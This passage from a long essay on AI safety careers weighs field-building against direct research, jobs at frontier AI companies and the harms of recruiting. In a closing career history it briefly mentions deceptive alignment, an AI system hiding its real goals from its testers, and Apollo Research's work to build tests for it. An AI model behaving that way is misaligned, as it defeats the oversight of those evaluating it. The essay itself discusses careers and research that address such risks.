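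Researchers could test the effect of university groups by randomizing whole universities. If students at 60 universities wanted to start an AI safety group, a funder could support 30 of them, chosen at random, immediately and the other 30 two years later. Researchers would then count how many graduates of each university entered the field. Counting all graduates, not only group members, would also capture people whom a bad group had put off. The study would be slow and noisy because only a few students at each university would go into AI safety in any year.

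People who expect transformative AI within a few years can fairly object to waiting for five-year outcomes before funding anything. But a programme can keep running during the study, and the difference in jobs after the first year would already be better evidence than another survey of alumni.

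## Who should do direct work and who should enable others

The multiplier formula compares two kinds of work that one person could do. But AI safety needs both researchers and people to train, manage and fund them, so the best job for one person depends on who else is available.

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* defines comparative advantage as the job in which a person does the most good after accounting for coordination with others, which need not be the job they do best. In the discussion of *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a reader quotes an example from the economist Greg Mankiw. Even if LeBron James can mow his lawn faster than anyone else, someone else should mow it if he could spend those two hours earning $30,000 by filming a commercial.

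### A good researcher who should run the training programme

Imagine an AI safety institute that can pay for one researcher and one person to run its training programme. Amara and Ben are the only candidates, and the table shows how many units of good each would do in a year.

| | Research | Training programme |
|---|---|---|
| Amara | 10 | 9 |
| Ben | 8 | 3 |

Amara is a better researcher than Ben, and she would do more good in research than in training. But if she takes the research post, Ben has to run the programme, and together they do 10 + 3 = 13 units of good. If she runs the programme and Ben does the research, they do 9 + 8 = 17. Amara loses one unit by leaving research, while Ben would lose five, so Amara should run the programme.

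Amara's comparative advantage depends on Ben's abilities as well as her own. If she could do 15 units in research instead of 10, the totals would be 15 + 3 = 18 with her in research and 9 + 8 = 17 with her running the programme, so she should do research. She should also do research if her output there stayed at 10 but Ben could do 8 units running the programme, because the totals would again be 18 and 17.

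The example assumes that the institute has only one post of each kind. If it could employ both of them as researchers and drop the programme, they would do 18 units, which is more than 17. The example also assumes that Ben will adapt to Amara's choice. If he insists on running the programme whatever she does, she adds 10 units by doing research and nothing by joining him.

80,000 Hours therefore advises people to start with the job in which they would do the most good if nobody else reacted, then adjust for what they know about other people. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* calls this a portfolio approach, which means asking how all the job seekers would ideally be spread across the open roles and moving towards that. Thinking about replaceability can get people into the habit of looking for a job nobody else would take, and the portfolio approach corrects this. Amara's replaceability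 as a researcher matters only because she has something else useful to do.

### How Todd came to run 80,000 Hours

In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a man the organisation calls Matt, presumably the Matt Wage of the haste consideration, were both considering whether to become its chief executive or earn to give and fund it along with other new projects. They compared themselves and decided that Todd would be better at running the organisation and Matt would earn more, so Todd ran it and Matt earned to give.

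Leaving aside what Matt would do, Todd might have done more good by earning to give. But 80,000 Hours needed only one chief executive, and a chief executive with a donor could achieve more than two employees with little money or two donors with little to fund. They also chose their roles because both wanted jobs that they would enjoy and that would build career capital.

This case was unusually easy because it involved two jobs and two people who knew each other. With a third person involved, Matt might have taken the second job if Todd had taken the first, but a stranger might have taken the first if Todd had taken the second. Nobody can check the original judgement, because Matt never ran 80,000 Hours.

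80,000 Hours extends the idea to a group of 60 people. Thirty can each do 3 units of direct work or donate $4, and the other thirty can each do 1 unit or donate $2. Every direct worker costs $2. If the second thirty all earn to give, they raise $60, which pays for the first thirty to do 90 units of work. If 20 of the higher earners donate instead, they raise $80, which pays for the remaining 40 people, but those 40 do only 60 units. The lower earners should earn to give because the others are three times as good at direct work but only twice as good at making money.

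A high salary isn't enough to show that someone should earn to give. 80,000 Hours says that some people doing direct work could donate over $500,000 a year if they earned to give instead. It says people make a similar mistake when they conclude that they should do research because they are analytical. Many people in effective altruism are analytical, and several who could have been researchers probably did more good in operations.

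### Bergal's claim about marginal hires

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal argues that too many people have chosen direct work. She means the marginal hires at larger organisations, the people those organisations came close to not hiring. Her examples are Redwood, Apollo Research, METR and Epoch, which study AI systems or AI progress; RAND and GovAI, which do policy research; the UK's AI Security Institute; and Anthropic's safety teams. She thinks many of these hires could found a leading field-building organisation, or join one early enough to help set its strategy, and would do more good there.

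Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, doesn't know how many of them have that ability, but he thinks those who do should strongly consider it. He also thinks a rule of thumb against joining MATS in its early days would have been bad, since he can't rank Redwood above MATS.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on his doubt. Suppose a marginal hire does 10 units of good a year in her present job, and a new field-building organisation does 100 if it succeeds and none if it fails. She should found one if her chance of success is above 10%. Now suppose a fifth of marginal hires have a 30% chance of success and the rest have a 2% chance. If they all leave to found organisations, they do an average of 7.6 units each, less than before. If only the fifth with the better chance leave, they average 30 units each, triple what they did before. Bergal's suggestion could therefore be good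 advice for many people even if most should ignore it, and it is useful mainly to those who can tell which group they are in.

Joining a young organisation is less risky than founding one. Bergal looks for people who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled, good at operations or good at explaining the subject, and doesn't expect anyone to have all four traits. The first three matter most for running programmes and events, which in her experience can change people's careers even if they aren't exceptionally good. Writing and videos are riskier, because most reach few people and a handful reach very many.

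Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood, agrees with Bergal but puts more weight on people who do both research and field-building, since he thinks the two complement each other. For someone who would make a good mentor but a poor founder, his advice is better than Bergal's, and a decision to follow it is easier to reverse.

Julian Hazell and Trevor Levin, who both work on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, side with Bergal more fully. Hazell would move "a decent number" of people from research and policy into field-building if he could. Levin says many projects lack a founder or would be much more useful with a couple of excellent hires, and that field-building offers more social contact and quicker feedback than most work. Bergal chose whom to ask, however, and Hazell and Levin's agreement counts for less because they are her colleagues. Shlegeris and Greenblatt's agreement counts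 for somewhat more, since Redwood would lose staff if people followed her advice.

The commenter on Bergal's post ranked public understanding of AI above technical research. If that view is right, a programme that trains researchers adds little value, however well it recruits. A researcher who writes clearly might then have good reason to leave research to become a journalist or advise officials, but not to help run a research fellowship.

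### The shortage of generalists

The most detailed evidence for Bergal's side came a month later. In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, Topaz, agucova and Bates (2026) draw on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They argue that the field is short of programme managers, chiefs of staff, operations staff, founders and people who can lead organisations.

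Kairos and Constellation expect around 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and seven other fellowships to train about 300. 80,000 Hours gives nearly the same figures but credits them to Kairos and Constellation. Both sources therefore rely on one estimate, which the two organisations published in a post promoting a programme for generalists.

Most of the 300 won't become field-builders either. The seven fellowships cover journalism, entrepreneurship, communications, American and European policy, and university organising. Topaz and colleagues estimate that only 5 to 10 field-building generalists a year get jobs through the two main routes, Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship for student organisers and a few places on Constellation's Astra Fellowship.

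The ratio of researchers to other fellows, roughly seven or eight to one, is weak evidence of a shortage of generalists, because a shortage depends on how many generalists the field needs. The post puts the existing field at a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, or roughly ten to one, so the new fellows may be less tilted towards research than the people already in the field.

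Vacancies are better evidence. According to Topaz and colleagues, a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who meet the basic requirements. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. One round of its policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, but its search for someone to help run the fellowship found only a few qualified people.

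The person hired adds more when the pool of applicants is smaller. On the bell curve used earlier for job applicants (an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 15), the best of 40 would do about 6 units more than the second best, and the best of three would do about 13 more. If only one qualified person applies, the post may stay empty without them. A capable generalist will therefore often add more than an equally capable researcher, provided the jobs are about equally useful.

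Topaz and colleagues claim that generalists are harder to find than researchers, and that this shortage limits how well the field can use its money and ideas. They don't claim that generalists matter more, though they do think additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially those outside the top 10%, and that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* offers a simple rule for people already in the field, which is to ask which traits are in short supply and fill the gap if they have one of them.

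### Missing experience or missing context?

It is less clear what the rejected applicants lack. Topaz and colleagues distinguish "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes and people. They think an experienced professional from outside can do hard ops without knowing much about AI safety, but that soft ops requires commitment to the cause and enough knowledge of the field to notice good opportunities.

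*AI safety is maturing*, a separate inquiry into the same shortage, has a different emphasis. Several participants thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas the judgement and outside contacts that senior roles need take years or decades to acquire. A reader who runs a career bootcamp was surprised to hear of the shortage, because many accomplished professionals come to the bootcamp wanting to make this kind of move.

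If the context takes only weeks to learn, employers are creating part of the shortage. Topaz and colleagues count people as qualified only if they already have meaningful AI safety context, which for these roles means more than a BlueDot course. An employer could instead hire the best manager they can find, regardless of background, and spend the first two months teaching them the field. But one organiser of educational programmes replied to the post that they had struggled with outside hires because context mattered so much, and that they had found many of their best people by watching which volunteers got things done.

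The disagreement is encouraging for an experienced manager, who could test it with a few weeks of reading and a small project. Recent graduates have a harder problem. They can learn the context, but employers are reluctant to give important operational roles to people who have never held one.

The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation announced in the post, is meant to give such people a track record. It offered 15 to 30 people a budget, office space and mentors for three months from June 2026, so that they could design and run their own projects. The organisers hoped that most residents looking for work would have full-time jobs within a year. If 16 of 30 residents found field-building jobs, that would be more than the 5 to 10 people who now get such jobs each year. Other programmes are starting to offer similar experience. In August 2026, Covarrubias advertised 18 generalist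 or other non-research projects in the autumn round of SPAR, a part-time research programme that Kairos runs.

80,000 Hours warns people to ask whether a shortage will last before they train for it. A few dozen new generalists a year wouldn't flood a field that employs a few hundred, but they would matter to someone who plans to spend three years preparing for one of these jobs. People who could do the work now have the strongest reason to respond to the shortage.

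### The case for direct work

Training programmes depend on mentors who do the work they teach. If each mentor takes four fellows a year, 2,000 research fellows need 500 mentors, a large number for a field in which Stephen McAleese counted about 600 technical staff in 2025. Moving an experienced researcher into running a fellowship would give the fellows a better organiser but could leave them with one fewer mentor.

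The career of Adam Kaufman, one of the people Bergal interviewed, shows how direct work and enabling others fit together. He joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club and met Shlegeris at one of the club's retreats. He then did MATS at Redwood and stayed on as an employee. Kaufman thinks the club, the conversation with Shlegeris and MATS all made a difference. The club and MATS needed organisers, and both the conversation and MATS needed a research organisation with something to teach him.

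Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, took part in an effective altruism group at Cambridge and had a call with 80,000 Hours, then did three research internships. He considers his work in the first close to useless and his work in the second not especially impactful, but the second made research feel like a real career with skills he could learn. At Anthropic he found an excellent mentor in the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Recruiting could not have replaced that mentor, and interpretability would have been much harder to teach if nobody had been doing it.

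Direct work can also attract recruits, and 80,000 Hours accepts that for someone with exceptional prospects in research or policy, doing that work may also be the best way to build the field. This fits the version of the first example in which Amara's research is worth 15 units. Ben would be a poor substitute for her, both for her employer and for anyone who wanted to learn from her.

These arguments support direct work for the best researchers and for people willing to mentor, but they are much weaker for a marginal hire who mentors nobody and whose employer had several other good applicants. Bergal has such hires in mind.

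### Career capital

Direct work usually builds more career capital. 80,000 Hours points out that employers outside AI safety understand what a researcher or a senator's technology adviser does, while few will know why organising an AI policy fellowship matters. Researchers publish papers they can show to their next employer. They also tend to develop deeper expertise and get more guidance from experienced colleagues. Technical jobs pay more at the median, though many field-building organisations match private-sector pay for similar roles.

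Field-building projects can grow from a pilot to hundreds of participants within a year or two, because organisers can survey the people they reach and improve the next round. Early staff gain responsibility quickly and meet a large part of the field. 80,000 Hours expects social and entrepreneurial skills to be hard to automate, which would make them more valuable as AI improves. This is a forecast, but it is reasonable to consider it when comparing field-building with a research career that AI might cut short.

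Moving from direct work to field-building is generally easier than moving the other way, so someone who is unsure has good reason to try direct work first. If she finds after two years that she would rather run programmes, her research will help her win the respect of the people she wants to recruit. If she starts with programmes, she may struggle to persuade a laboratory to hire her later.

People can still move between direct and enabling work. Gabriel Wu ran Harvard's AI safety club and now works on alignment at OpenAI, although he had also attended a research bootcamp and applied for a research internship. Ryan Kidd helped run an effective altruism group during his physics doctorate, became a MATS fellow, and sent one of the organisers a document on how he would improve the programme, which he now directs. Both did some of each kind of work before settling, which is probably the safest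 plan for a student.

Career capital is worth less to people who expect transformative AI within a few years, because they will have less time to use it. But fear of a dead end may still keep good people out of field-building. One reader of Bergal's post suggested that funders promise a monthly stipend for up to five years to selected people who try to start something, fail, and can't find another decent job. The reader expected most of them to find work within months, so the promise would cost little. Funders who believe that capable people can easily move back could show it by making this promise.

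### Questions to ask before choosing

Most people can't rank every job against every other candidate, but they can find out enough to improve on a guess.

- **Who would do this job if I didn't?** 80,000 Hours suggests asking a hiring manager how much good you would do, how much the next candidate would do, and what that candidate would do if you were hired. It also suggests asking what yearly donation the organisation would accept in place of you. If a research institute would take $50,000 and a training programme wouldn't take $300,000, the programme probably needs you more, assuming that the two use money about equally well.
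- **Whom am I comparing myself with?** People tend to compare themselves with their friends. Someone whose friends are all brilliant organisers may think she is a mediocre one, even if she is better than almost everyone applying for such jobs.
- **Do I have a background that few others in the field have?** Greg Lewis, a doctor who had researched the impact of medicine for 80,000 Hours, concluded that he could do more good outside it. Few of the other researchers were doctors, so he thought his comparative advantage probably lay in research on biological risks.
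- **What have I already got other people to do?** Running a reading group or a weekend workshop is better evidence than a personality test. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety and found that research didn't interest her. After running other events, she founded The Curve, a conference that brings together people who disagree about AI.
- **Which work do I want more people to do?** Someone who thinks most current safety research is useless shouldn't recruit for it in general, but could still help people into the part that seems worthwhile.
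- **Can I try both within a few months?** A researcher can mentor one student or help at a retreat, and an organiser can attempt a small research project. If the researcher's student makes rapid progress while her own project stalls, she has learned something that no hiring manager could have told her.

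## When helping people into AI work does harm

An hour of good field-building can enable many hours of direct work, according to 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety*. By the same reasoning, bad field-building can multiply harmful work. In the formula for the years of work a recruiter gains, the recruits' effectiveness can be negative, in which case each extra recruit makes things worse.

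Suppose a programme brings 12 people into AI. Ten of them do 1 unit of good each, and the other two do 6 units of harm each. The total is 10 − 12 = −2, so the programme does net harm even though five out of six recruits do good. In general, if one harmful recruit cancels out the work of *H* helpful ones, a programme does net harm if more than 1 in *H* + 1 of its recruits are harmful. That limit is one in seven when *H* is 6 and one in 31 when *H* is 30.

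Recruits count only if the programme changed what they did. If the two harmful recruits would have taken the same jobs anyway, the programme does 10 units of good. If they took those jobs because of the programme, and six of the ten helpful recruits would have entered the field regardless, it does 4 units of good and 12 of harm, for a net of −8. A high placement rate therefore can't show that a programme helped, because a few of the remaining alumni may do a lot of damage.

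### How recruits and advice go wrong

People worry most about recruits who speed up AI development. A student who learns machine learning at a safety bootcamp can use it to build more capable models, which leaves less time to make them safe.

Poor safety work can be worse than none if people rely on it. For example, a weak test that passes a dangerous model may lead a company to release it. Field-builders can also put off people whose help they need. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) warns that arguing badly about catastrophic risk can make colleagues find the arguments for caution unconvincing. A clumsy course organiser could have the same effect on students, one of whom may later run an AI laboratory.

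Bad advice is dangerous because everyone who follows it makes the same mistake. The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, discusses MacAskill's admission that 80,000 Hours promoted earning to give so heavily partly as a marketing strategy, and that this may have been a mistake. Sam Bankman-Fried had already followed the advice by the time MacAskill made this admission, and it had been public for years.

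In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal accepts that field-building can do harm, but she expects it to be very positive on average when the people running it are thoughtful and know the field well. That condition is demanding, and people who run bad programmes probably think they meet it. If she is right that events needn't be exceptionally good to change careers, mediocre ones can also change careers for the worse.

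### Field-building and the AI companies

One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people to take existential risk seriously. The commenter wrote that anyone who counts those companies among the results of field-building should probably conclude that it has done far more harm than good so far.

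Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, found this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts the harms so broadly must count the benefits just as broadly, including a community that is publicly known for its long-standing worry about AI and that other people now consult. Bergal agreed, and guessed that without the movement the world would be facing the same risks more blindly. She added that future field-building can't speed up AI nearly as much as past efforts may have, because AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere.

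Nobody can check what would have happened without the movement. Bergal's point about the future is stronger, and is the one that matters to someone choosing a job today. But it only shows that the harm per recruit has fallen. The good each recruit does has probably fallen too, since the safety field has grown.

In the same discussion, one commenter imagined 10,000 people doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and 1,000 working on safety. If MATS sent 500 people into each, which the commenter considered very pessimistic, safety research would grow by 50% and capabilities research by 5%, and the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. Even so, whether MATS helped overall would depend on how much damage the extra capabilities research did.

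Someone from MATS replied that its alumni hold about eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, and guessed that one typical new safety researcher offsets about 100 capabilities researchers, or perhaps ten. Either guess makes MATS look excellent. But better placement data won't settle this dispute, because people disagree about how much good or harm each job does. A critic who thinks one capabilities researcher undoes the work of ten safety researchers would conclude from the same ratio that MATS does net harm. The commenter who feared that current safety methods speed up AI progress would count some of the safety jobs as harmful too.

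Habryka thinks some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or to places that reward helping others understand what is happening. The test is useful because a programme can apply it before anyone has a job.

### 80,000 Hours' case for working at AI companies

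Jobs at the companies that build the most capable AI models are the hardest to judge, because these companies hire people both to make AI safer and to make it more powerful. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are among the best in the world for reducing risk and others may be extremely harmful.

It recommends work on alignment and interpretability, some governance research, writing the rules a company follows before it releases a model, and protecting models from theft. People doing this work inside a company can use stronger models and more computing power than they could outside, and they know the people who build the systems they are trying to make safe. A responsible company could also set an example. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied further development to safety measures, and 80,000 Hours thinks this policy influenced similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

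But 80,000 Hours also thinks that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up AI. It advises against jobs in scaling up models, product, marketing, sales, human resources and operations unless the applicant trusts the company enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. It guesses that protecting models from theft does good even at an irresponsible company, while working in communications there does not.

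Helping people into work that speeds up AI may be justified in some cases. If progress slows now while the supply of computer chips keeps growing, developers may later use those chips to make a sudden jump, leaving society less time to adapt at the most dangerous stage. An unusually careful company that stays ahead might also keep reckless ones out of the lead. Both arguments could be right, but people who already want these jobs have a strong motive to believe them.

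The advice became more cautious between versions. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought that many jobs advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, wouldn't be harmful, and that career capital was probably the biggest effect of working at a leading company early in a career. Koehler (2024) introduced the revised version on the EA Forum in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* and explained that events over the following year had made the organisation more concerned. The revision describes how OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he returned and replaced the board. Several senior safety staff then resigned, reportedly because their team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

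80,000 Hours still rates the career capital from these jobs among the best available, and it discusses an argument for taking one even if the work is slightly harmful. An anonymous expert pointed out that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more capabilities researcher would increase that number by only 1/6,000, while the skills and connections might let the person do much more for safety later.

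Even a small share of the added risk can mean many deaths. If 6,000 researchers together raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, each would add an average of 1 in 600,000 to that chance. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 13,000 expected deaths per researcher. Defenders of AI safety count equally small reductions in risk as a great deal of good, so they can't dismiss increases of the same size. 80,000 Hours is wary of the expert's argument because people could use it to justify unethical actions, but it doesn't rule the argument out.

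### The dispute over the job board

80,000 Hours lists jobs at AI companies on its job board, and some readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong have repeatedly asked it to stop. They point out that a visitor can go straight from a listing to an application without reading the warnings. They also think that being listed by 80,000 Hours makes the companies look more reputable. One critic objected to listings for jobs that seemed to have little to do with safety, such as IT support and product management.

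Staff at 80,000 Hours have replied that they don't list capabilities jobs at the leading companies. They say they wouldn't list a job they considered harmful, even if they hoped a reader would do less damage in it than someone else. They also wouldn't list a job that does good only if the person does it badly. They ask readers to report mistakes, and they took down one engineering job after a complaint.

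This is a reasonable policy, but it doesn't help visitors who never see the warnings, and adding a sentence to each listing would take little work. The reputation problem is harder, since choosing jobs carefully may make the endorsement more valuable to the company. 80,000 Hours also discloses a conflict of interest. Karnofsky, who co-founded its main funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

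A commenter on the 2023 review compared these jobs to working for an oil company, or to joining the Manhattan Project after a physicist had calculated a 10% chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The writer from 80,000 Hours replied that AI companies are different, because it is unclear whether advances in AI are good or bad overall, and a careful project could greatly reduce existential risk. This answers the oil comparison better than the Manhattan Project comparison. Someone who believes a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone needs a much stronger reason to join it than uncertainty about its other effects.

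### Can safety research itself do harm?

Some critics think even the safety jobs do more harm than good. Companies can point to their safety teams to attract idealistic engineers and argue against stricter laws. Safety research can also make products more useful. 80,000 Hours gives the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made the models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. It still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, but says people disagree strongly about which research does.

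The critics' best argument is that safety work may lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and safety research would cut that to 4%, after which the company would release it. The research removes 6 percentage points of risk if the company would have released the system anyway, but adds 4 if the company would never have released it. The research therefore does harm on average only if the chance that the company would have held back was above 60%.

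This objection is therefore stronger if companies would hold back dangerous systems than if they would release them whatever the risk. But holding a system back often only delays its release. If the company would have released the same system a year later with the same 10% risk, the research probably helped.

One critic went further and doubted that anyone could ever control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In that case, safety research would only give companies false confidence. This objection applies to nearly all research on controlling such systems, wherever people do it, and those who agree with it should try to stop anyone from building them.

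### George and the keener rival

Defenders of these jobs often reply that someone will fill them anyway, so it had better be someone careful. In 1973 Bernard Williams described a case that tests this reply. George, a chemist who morally opposes chemical weapons, gets an offer to work on them. If he refuses, another chemist will take the job and pursue it with far more zeal. Williams argued that George still has a strong moral reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments.

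The numbers below are invented. The last column shows what happens if the employer would hire the rival whether or not you take a job there.

| Job | You would do | Rival would do | You add if you replace the rival | You add if the rival is hired too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George's weapons work | −3 | −10 | 7 | −3 |
| Building more capable AI | −12 | −10 | −2 | −12 |
| AI safety research | 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

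George's taking the job seems to lead to a better outcome because he would do it badly and keep out someone better at it. An engineer who is offered a job building more capable AI is usually in the opposite position. 80,000 Hours points out that a job offer is evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talented people, so the last column may be more accurate. 80,000 Hours adds that, under common-sense morality, people shouldn't do harmful work themselves, even if somebody else would do it.

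MacAskill accepts Williams's verdict on George but thinks few people are in George's position. Many young people have no deep commitment against the careers open to them. Others have such a commitment, but it rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner, for example, might refuse to work for an oil company even though donating from that salary would do more for the climate. MacAskill cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but used the income to support Karl Marx. He thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

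MacAskill answers the objection that some careers do harm with two conditions, and a career needs to meet only one of them. The first is that nobody is worse off than they would have been if someone else had taken the job. An engineer at an oil company who causes no more emissions than the next applicant would have, and gives away much of her salary, makes some people better off and nobody worse off. MacAskill thinks that well-informed victims of climate change would ask her to take the job.

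The second condition is that the harm is an unintended side effect of a much greater good. MacAskill thinks saving 101 people isn't enough to justify foreseeably killing 100. He also cites the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than someone else would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

A Uehiro Centre post objects that replaceability alone could excuse drug dealing or dropping a nuclear bomb, as long as someone else was willing to do it. MacAskill does exclude careers such as contract killing, partly because morally sensitive people couldn't bring themselves to pursue them. The post answers that people who do terrible things often think of themselves as good, and gives the example of the drug lord Pablo Escobar, who built houses and schools. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested drawing the line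 at actions that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights. The post's writer replied with a case in which ten hitmen poison a victim, each giving a dose too small to kill on its own, and argued that all ten have done something terrible.

Engineers at an AI company are more like the ten hitmen than like George's rival in that none of them will build a dangerous system alone. Unlike the hitmen, they don't intend anyone's death, so their work falls under MacAskill's second condition, which requires the good it does to be much greater than the risk. The work doesn't meet his first condition, because a talented engineer exposes everyone to slightly more danger than the replacement would. Donations can't make up for that added danger if the danger is extinction.

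The comparison with George mostly fails for a safety researcher, who wants to do the job well and whose doing it well is supposed to make the company's products less dangerous. But the point about integrity still applies to someone who thinks the whole company should stop. They would have to help an organisation they oppose, and their views may slowly change under the influence of their colleagues.

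### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith was in roughly that position. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about the risk that AI systems would seek power. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained why he was joining a company whose technology he thought had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. Forethought's profile, *Joe Carlsmith*, describes his job as working on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic's model should behave.

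His main reason was that this work is difficult, increasingly important and unusually well suited to a philosopher who has studied AI risk. He also wanted to see first-hand the pressures he had been writing about. He took seriously the objection that the greatest danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, so better instructions won't help much.

He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but was less sure than he would have liked. The AI industry seemed worse to him without Anthropic, though its staff might then be doing other valuable work. He accepted that employees normally strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so someone at a harmful company should expect to do harm. But he knew people whose own work seemed to outweigh this, so he didn't think Anthropic's overall effect settled whether he should go.

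Carlsmith considered several other objections:

- **Critics can restrain AI companies better from outside.** He replied that the world also needs to learn how to make AI safe, and that companies can help to slow things down by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.
- **Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety.** He thought this was a real problem and admitted that he was adding to it.
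- **He would no longer speak freely.** Anthropic agreed that he needed approval only for writing about his work there. If he ended up writing much less than he wanted to, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.
- **His job would make people trust the company more than they should.** He wrote the essay partly to prevent this, and stated that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

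The essay's weakest point is its defence of the company. Carlsmith thinks the benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk of building it, and that the only good excuse for trying is that someone else would build it anyway. This is the argument put to George, applied to a whole company. Carlsmith considers the reply that Anthropic should act as it wants every company to act, and answers that some rivals would continue whatever the others did. That may be true of some rivals, but anyone who credits Anthropic with spreading its safety policies to competitors should also expect its speed to push them to go faster.

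Readers asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in a company whose model he was helping to shape, since putting safety first could cost him a lot of money. He agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly because he could donate the money and partly for personal reasons such as security and family. He said he might give them up later. He also pointed out that if only safety staff gave up their shares, safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, and some good researchers would choose capabilities work. An Anthropic employee said the value of their shares hardly affected their decisions. Another reader replied, fairly, that people often don't notice what influences them.

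### Influence from inside, and leaving

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells staff at AI companies that they have rare expertise and influence that may soon disappear. Its examples all come from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led the company's governance work, is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left and co-wrote *AI 2027*.

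Supporters of these jobs can take this as evidence that careful people inside a company gain influence they can use for good. But two of the three examples are people who left, so they are better evidence that these jobs build career capital than that employees can change a company from inside. The examples are also successes that 80,000 Hours selected, and they don't include employees who raised concerns and were ignored.

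Carlsmith thought that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would. A reader of his essay quoted an interview in which Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said that if he ran an AI company, he would stop when a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would lead governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. The people making that political guess would have a great deal to lose if the company stopped.

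Employees can at least make it easier for themselves to leave. 80,000 Hours recommends saving enough to live on for six to twelve months, keeping friends outside the company and continuing to talk to people who work on safety elsewhere. It thinks people who are unusually sensitive to money or social pressure probably shouldn't take these jobs at all.

Recruiters and advisers who send people to AI companies should stay in touch with those people after they apply. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try for other roles instead. A programme that records only the employer's name would count someone who took one of those other roles as a success.

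## How researchers, funders and advocates have applied the reasoning

People in AI safety refer to expected value, counterfactual impact and the multiplier argument when they explain their career decisions, though few work through a formula before choosing a job. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal includes career histories from nine people whose work she rates highly, with what each thinks mattered most. She says she cherry-picked them, and Claude wrote most of the histories by summarizing what they told her. The histories illustrate how outside help can change a career, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

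### Nanda's trial year

Neel Nanda came across effective altruism at 14, through a Harry Potter fan fiction about clear thinking. A few years later he went to ESPR, a summer programme for teenagers, where he made friends who shared his interest. At Cambridge he still expected to go into finance, and he found AI safety "kind of weird and vague".

Before his call with 80,000 Hours, in his second year, he had been trying to work out whether he wanted to do AI safety for the rest of his life. The call made him realise that he could simply go and find out more. It also led to introductions to people in the field, some of whom he already knew but had never got round to asking for help.

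He graduated in 2020, when the pandemic made a master's degree unappealing, and nearly accepted a full-time job at Jane Street. He decided this would be too cautious and spent a year on his three internships instead. He then joined Anthropic and found that interpretability suited him.

The trial year was worth taking even if he thought it would probably fail. Suppose he gave himself a 20% chance of being suited to AI safety, and expected a career there to do twice as much good as donating from a trader's salary. With 40 working years ahead of him, the trial would cost one year of donations and gain 0.2 × 39 = 7.8 years' worth on average. Even a 3% chance would have justified the trial, provided that Jane Street would still have hired him a year later.

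### Hobbhahn's grant and Kidd's workshop

Someone handed Marius Hobbhahn *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of very capable AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals, paid him to do safety research on the side. He paused the doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023, and came to think the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system hides its real goals from the people testing it. As far as he could see, nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo Research to build them.

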